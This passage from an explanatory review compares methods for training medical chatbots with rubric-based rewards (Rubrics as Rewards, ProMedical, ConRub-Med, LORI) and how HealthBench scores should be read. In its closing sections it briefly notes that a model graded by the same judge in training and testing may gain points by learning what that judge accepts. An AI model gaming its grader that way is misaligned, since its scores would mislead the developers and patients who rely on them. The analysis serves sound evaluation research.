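Gunjal and colleagues turned rubrics into rewards in two ways. In the first, an LLM judge checks each item separately, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. The weights here total 5.3, so an answer that recommended the wrong dose, an item with a weight of 1.0, but met every other item would still score 0.81. In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then give a very low rating for a wrong dose alone, but nobody can see how it weighed the items. The LLM judge that Clifford and colleagues studied had the same drawback.

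Items must also be worded carefully if their points are to be added up. A pitfall item is supposed to describe avoiding a mistake, so that an answer earns points by meeting it. The pitfall item in this rubric describes making the mistake: "Does not mention the risks" of rapid overcorrection. If it were applied literally, an answer that left out the risks would earn 0.9 points.

The team trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, by having it write 16 answers to each question and reinforcing those that scored above the group's average, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. On HealthBench, the benchmark with physicians' rubrics, the version trained on single ratings scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on ratings given without a rubric or reference answer. It also scored slightly higher than the version trained on sums.

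A generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for each question. It applied the same items to every question, such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information. Gunjal and colleagues explain that such items miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes likely in answering it. For the acidosis question, the generic rubric doesn't give the right dose, so the judge has to supply it. If it can't, answers recommending 150 and 780 mEq can both pass as correct, and training won't favour the safer one.

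In a smaller experiment, the team trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others. Physicians had written rubrics for the same questions, which the team could use for comparison.

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
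| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues say that even the weakest rubric method significantly beat the judge with a reference answer, but the difference was 0.3 points. Reference answers seem to have contributed almost as much as the rubric format. Generated rubrics that drew on reference answers did about as well as the physicians' own, even though the test used physicians' rubrics.

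The weights mattered little. In another comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. Dawes similarly found that equal weights worked well as long as the right cues were on the list.

### Physicians' part in ProMedical

*ProMedical* gives physicians a larger role and treats safety separately from everything else. Its eight authors work for Xunfei Healthcare Technology, a healthcare AI company.

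They started with about 52,000 questions from public datasets and collected answers from three large models. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each question, following experts' instructions and a set of example rubrics. In each round, medical professionals corrected a batch of 500 rubrics, which then became examples for the next round. By the end, 96.4% of the rubrics passed the experts' review. The paper calls the rubrics "physician-derived", which is fair if it means that physicians guided and corrected them, but a language model wrote most of the text.

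GPT-4.1 then applied the rubrics to the answers, and its judgments matched the experts' 93.2% of the time. Most of the roughly 50,000 preference examples were therefore derived from the rubrics, rather than from physicians choosing the better answer in each pair.

Each rubric has three parts. Proficiency covers accuracy, completeness and similar requirements, with weights that add up to 1. Excellence covers extras such as empathy, and safety lists violations such as dangerous advice or a false claim to be a doctor. The team used the Bradley–Terry loss to train a reward model that compares two answers on one criterion at a time instead of overall.

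To train a chatbot, they combine the three parts:

reward = min(proficiency + α × bonus items met, 1 + β) − λ × safety violations

The number α sets the value of a bonus item, and β sets how far bonuses can lift the reward above 1. The penalty λ must be at least 1 + β, so that no amount of quality can make up for a violation. With β = 0.2 and λ = 1.3, a perfect answer with one violation gets −0.1, while a useless but safe answer gets 0.

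For ranking pairs, *ProMedical* uses a strict order instead. The answer with fewer violations wins, proficiency breaks ties, and bonuses break any ties that remain. The two rules can rank safe answers differently. With α = 0.1, an answer with proficiency of 0.75 and one bonus item gets a reward of 0.85 and beats an answer with proficiency of 0.80 and no bonus, but the strict order ranks the second answer higher.

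### Whose accuracy rose by 22 points?

According to the abstract, training Qwen3-8B with this reward improved overall accuracy by 22.3% and safety compliance by 21.7%. These figures match a different comparison in the main results, where plain Qwen3-8B and the trained reward model were both used to evaluate existing answers. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 64.30% to 86.55%, and accuracy on safety criteria rose from 65.64% to 87.39%. These percentage-point gains show that the trained reward model evaluates answers more accurately, but not that a chatbot gave 22% more accurate or safer advice.

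The company recruited ten physicians, each with at least five years of practice, to provide the reference judgments for this test by checking answers to 795 questions against the rubrics. They worked independently, spent about half an hour on each pair, and referred disagreements to a third senior physician. Their agreement was high (a weighted kappa of 0.88). However, an appendix also lists GPT-4.1 as the adjudicator for pairwise comparisons, so the model's exact role is unclear. The safety result is based on only 230 pairs.

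The team did train a chatbot, using Qwen3-8B as the starting model, and compared it with chatbots trained on three other rewards:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | ProMedical's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical's preference data | 46.3 | 69.5 |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | 46.3 | 71.8 |
| InfiMed-ORBIT, another rubric method | 47.4 | 70.2 |
| *ProMedical* | 53.6 | 76.4 |

The 6.2-point lead on HealthBench is the more convincing result because the company did not write that test. The comparison doesn't include Qwen3-8B before training, so we can't tell how much the chatbot improved. The physicians judged a fixed set of answers, and a language model presumably graded the new ones.

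The evidence for the safety penalty itself is weak. *ProMedical* reports that replacing it with a milder one lowered the reward model's safety score from 90.26% to 82.65%. But the main results list 90.26% as the same model's proficiency accuracy and give its safety scores as 87.39% and 88.50%. At least one of the tables must be mislabelled, so this experiment can't show whether the stricter penalty helped.

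### Weighted sums, vetoes and priorities

A small example shows how the three ways of combining criteria differ. Answer X is accurate, clear and complete but harmful. Answer Y is accurate and harmless but incomplete and less clear. Answer Z is as accurate, clear and complete as X and carries only a slight risk of harm.

| Answer | Accuracy | Harmlessness | Clarity | Completeness | Equal-weight average |
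|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.725 |
| Z | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

With equal weights, the harmful answer X scores 0.75 and Y scores 0.725. A veto on any answer with harmlessness below 0.5 rejects X, so Y ranks above it. The veto doesn't affect Z, which has a much higher average than Y. A strict order with harmlessness first also puts Y above X, but it puts Y above Z too, because Y's lead of 0.1 on harmlessness outweighs any difference in the other criteria.

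The strict order seems wrong if the slight risk in Z is, for example, an unclear sentence about a minor side effect. The veto seems better, but someone has to choose the cut-off, and an answer at 0.49 is rejected while one at 0.51 gets no special penalty.

A heavier weight on harmlessness can have much of the same effect. If harmlessness counts 1.2 times as much as each other criterion, Y already beats X. To guarantee that a fully harmless answer beats a fully harmful one, harmlessness must count more than the other three criteria together. This is how ProMedical's λ works. With such a weight, Z would still beat Y, because Z loses only a tenth of the points for harmlessness.

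When all the answers to a training question are harmful, a veto that gives every rejected answer the same low reward doesn't teach the model which is least bad. ProMedical subtracts λ for each violation, so an answer with one violation still scores higher than an answer with two. However, two answers with one violation each can receive the same penalty even if one could kill the patient.

### Can choices reveal the order of priorities?

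All these rules require someone to decide that safety comes first. Reversing MOOVE's contradictory votes imposed a similar priority from outside. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) proposed LORI, a method that infers priorities from the choices themselves. A lexicographic order works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

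LORI replaces the single score of the Bradley–Terry model with several scores in order of priority, and it treats small differences as ties. With two scores,

P(A preferred) = P(A clearly better on score 1) + P(no clear difference on score 1) × P(A clearly better on score 2)

P(A clearly better on a score) = σ(c × (A's score − B's score − ε))

The threshold ε is the smallest difference that matters, and c measures how consistently the judge applies it. Suppose c is 3 and ε is 1 for both scores. If answer A leads by 2 on the first score and trails by 2 on the second, it wins about 95% of the time. If the answers tie on the first score and A leads by 2 on the second, A wins about 91% of the time.

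Fitting the model estimates the scores, their order and the thresholds together. The model becomes the Bradley–Terry model when it has one score and a threshold of zero.

Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated clinicians' first priority was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above a safe level, and their second was to shrink the tumour. After training on 1,000 comparisons of treatment histories, LORI correctly predicted 92.4% of new preferences, compared with 89.1% for a method that used a single score. The test favoured LORI because the researchers had generated the preferences with its own formula.

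They then applied it to real decisions about donated livers in the United States in 2019. The data covered 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs, and yielded about 2.45 million comparisons between the patient who received an organ and others who were waiting. The two possible criteria were need (how soon a patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many days of life the transplant would add).

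In the reward inferred by LORI, need came first. If one patient's need was greater by more than about 65 days, practically no difference in benefit could outweigh it. In the reward inferred by the single-score method, about 1.6 extra days of benefit made up for each extra day of need, however large the gap.

The result fits American practice, where the allocation system offers livers to patients based on a score of how sick they are, and clinicians then accept or decline. LORI may therefore have recovered the official rule more than the clinicians' own values. It also considered only two criteria, both chosen in advance. The researchers did not apply LORI to language models' answers, where a team might have a few thousand votes and many more possible criteria.

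### What a veto costs when safety ratings are noisy

A grader that wrongly flags an answer as harmful distorts the reward more under a veto than under a weighted sum. In the equal-weight example, this mistake would lower the answer's score by at most 0.25. Under ProMedical's reward, it lowers the score by more than the answer could gain from perfect accuracy and every bonus.

False alarms add up when a rubric has several grounds for a veto. If there are five grounds and the grader wrongly applies each one to 1% of safe answers, it will veto about 5% of safe answers (assuming the mistakes are independent). If 20 of 1,000 answers are dangerous and the grader catches 87% of them, it will veto about 17 dangerous answers and 49 of the 980 safe ones, so about three in four vetoes will be mistakes.

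ProMedical's reward model did much better than that on its own benchmark. It caught 86.8% of violations, and 91.5% of the answers it flagged contained one. But where violations are rarer, a larger share of its flags would be false alarms. GPT-4.1, which labelled the training data, also missed violations and raised false alarms. Before experts corrected its labels, about 64% of its errors were false alarms by the paper's definitions.

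If false alarms follow a pattern, training can teach the model the wrong behavior. In one of ProMedical's cases, a user began a question about an aunt's liver cancer with "If you are a doctor". The answer disclosed that it came from an AI, then gave sympathetic, useful information. The first rubric vetoed it for not playing the part of a doctor. An expert objected, and the revised rubric counts the disclaimer as a safety feature. Without that correction, training would have discouraged the chatbot from disclosing that it was an AI.

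The veto is harder to judge in another case, where the rubric rejected an answer that said raised levels of two pancreatic enzymes confirmed acute pancreatitis, and accepted one that called the diagnosis most likely. The patient had severe abdominal pain, and doctors often do diagnose pancreatitis from typical pain and a sufficiently raised enzyme level. A veto on firm diagnoses could therefore reject an answer whose firm diagnosis is correct.

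Requiring two graders to agree before a veto would help if their mistakes were independent. In the example above, wrong vetoes would fall from 49 to two or three, while correct ones would fall from 17 to 15. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, so a physician would be a better second grader for a sample of vetoed answers. For a strict order, a threshold like LORI's ε offers some protection by stopping tiny, possibly accidental differences in safety ratings from deciding the outcome.

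### Consensus among language models

In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to reduce mistakes in the rubrics themselves. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each independently propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model removes faulty criteria and groups those that mean the same thing. A criterion is kept only if all three models proposed it, and physicians take no part in this consensus.

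Each question ends up with at most ten of these criteria and two general ones, all with equal weight. A judge marks each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the reward is the average, minus a penalty for very long answers. A wrong dose therefore scores lower than a missing one, whereas an ordinary yes-or-no rubric would give both the same score. But the reward is still a weighted sum, so two correct points and one dangerous error score the same 1/3 as one correct point and two omissions.

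When all eight answers to a question receive the same reward, a judge compares them in pairs, once in each order. A preference counts only if the same answer wins both times.

Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 5,166 questions and tested them on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and on five tests of medical knowledge and reasoning with answer keys:

| Test | 4B model before | 4B model after | 32B model before | 32B model after |
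|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 6.3 | 39.0 | 9.5 | 33.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 16.6 | 17.0 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| DiagnosisArena | 40.7 | 44.2 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| MedMCQA | 57.5 | 59.1 | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| PubMedQA | 76.4 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 74.4 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 78.4 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 86.1 |

The smaller model's HealthBench-Hard score rose by 32.7 points, but its scores on the other five tests changed by between −4.6 and +3.5 points. The larger model got worse on three of those five. Training on rubrics seems to have changed how the models answered open questions much more than it changed their knowledge.

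With yes-or-no scoring, the consensus rubrics produced a HealthBench-Hard score of 32.7, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 for rubrics from any one of the three models. Marking errors as −1 raised the score to 36.4, and the pairwise comparisons raised it to 39.0. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be partly due to chance.

The pairwise comparisons affected fewer than 1% of groups of answers, yet the model scored 30 points higher on an instruction-following test with them than without them. Luck is an especially plausible explanation for this side effect. Even with the comparisons, the model scored 12.6 points lower than it had before any training.

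### Two experts and 136 criteria

Zhu and colleagues also asked two medical experts to rate the criteria. They matched rubrics from the full process with rubrics from a single model for 17 questions, with eight criteria each, which made 136 criteria per condition. The experts worked independently and did not know where a criterion came from. The table shows the percentage that each expert accepted:

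| Property | Expert A, single model | Expert A, consensus | Expert B, single model | Expert B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medically valid | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Clinically relevant | 86.8 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 99.3 |
| Tests only one thing | 88.2 | 83.1 | 89.0 | 86.0 |
| Doesn't repeat another criterion | 97.8 | 95.6 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| All four | 76.5 | 79.4 | 72.8 | 78.7 |

Consensus raised the relevance of the criteria by 12.5 points in one expert's ratings and 13.2 in the other's, and the 95% intervals exclude zero. No other difference was clear, including the one in medical errors. The experts found hardly any of these in the single-model rubrics, so there was little for consensus to correct.

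The two experts agreed on relevance for 93.0% of the criteria, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.475. Each expert accepted about 93% of the criteria, so they would have agreed 87% of the time by chance. Kappa was 0.496 for validity, 0.573 for whether a criterion tested one thing, and 0.357 for repetition.

The experts rated only the criteria they were shown, so the study can't show whether the rubrics left out something important. Requiring three models to agree is likely to make such gaps more common. For example, if only one model proposes that a response should ask whether the patient is pregnant, the rule discards that criterion. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that unanimity can exclude useful criteria and that all three models may make the same error.

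### What a higher HealthBench score establishes

All three training projects rely on HealthBench as evidence. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and, according to Gunjal and colleagues, about 48,000 criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria for individual conversations, and a language model checks answers against them. OpenAI, which created the benchmark, validated a core set of 34 especially important criteria by checking that physicians agreed on them. Most of the other criteria rely on the judgment of the physicians who wrote them.

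This makes HealthBench a more independent test than a team's own rubrics. When Zhu and colleagues' model improves on it, training on criteria from language models has led the model to give answers that meet more of the criteria physicians wrote. Zhu and colleagues also used different judges for training (Qwen3-32B) and testing (GPT-4.1). Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for both, so their model could have gained points by learning what that judge accepts.

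Training and testing remain similar even with a different judge, because in both, a language model gives an answer credit for items on a list. A model that learns to cover more points will therefore tend to do well even on a list it has never seen. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this similarity matters. Their 4B model scored 39.0 on HealthBench-Hard, slightly above the 37.7 of GPT-5 Mini, one of the models that wrote its rubrics. But on MedXpertQA, a test of expert-level medical knowledge, it scored 17.0 and GPT-5 Mini scored 45.1, so the smaller model is probably not the better medical adviser.

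Physicians could compare answers from before and after training without seeing a rubric or knowing which was which, and separately mark any harmful error. At ProMedical's pace of half an hour per pair, one physician would need 150 hours to compare 300 pairs. None of the three projects reports such a comparison for its trained chatbot, and none measured patient outcomes.

### Written criteria and inferred criteria

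The projects differ in how much of the standard came from physicians:

| Project | Source of the criteria | Part played by physicians or medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | Wrote criteria for individual conversations |
| *ProMedical* | Gemini 3 Pro, following experts' instructions | Corrected samples of rubrics and judged 795 pairs |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | GPT-4o, from reference answers | Wrote some of the reference answers |
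| *ConRub-Med* | Agreement among three language models | Rated 272 criteria afterwards |
| LORI | Researchers, who chose need and benefit | Made some of the choices that LORI used to rank them |

Only LORI learned from choices. In the liver data, it inferred the relative priority of need and benefit, but the researchers had chosen those two criteria. It also wasn't used to train a language model. The three rewards used to train language models rely on criteria written by people or models. Those criteria may be good, but their success is not evidence that anyone has recovered the implicit criteria behind physicians' preferences.

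ProMedical's labels, for example, follow from the company's decision that any safety violation outweighs any advantage in proficiency. Physicians might choose differently when a violation is minor, such as an overconfident phrase in an otherwise excellent answer. The company could find out by asking physicians which answer they prefer overall in each of its 795 pairs, without showing them the rubrics, and fitting LORI to their choices. If safety did not rank first, the company would have to decide whether to change the rule or overrule the physicians.
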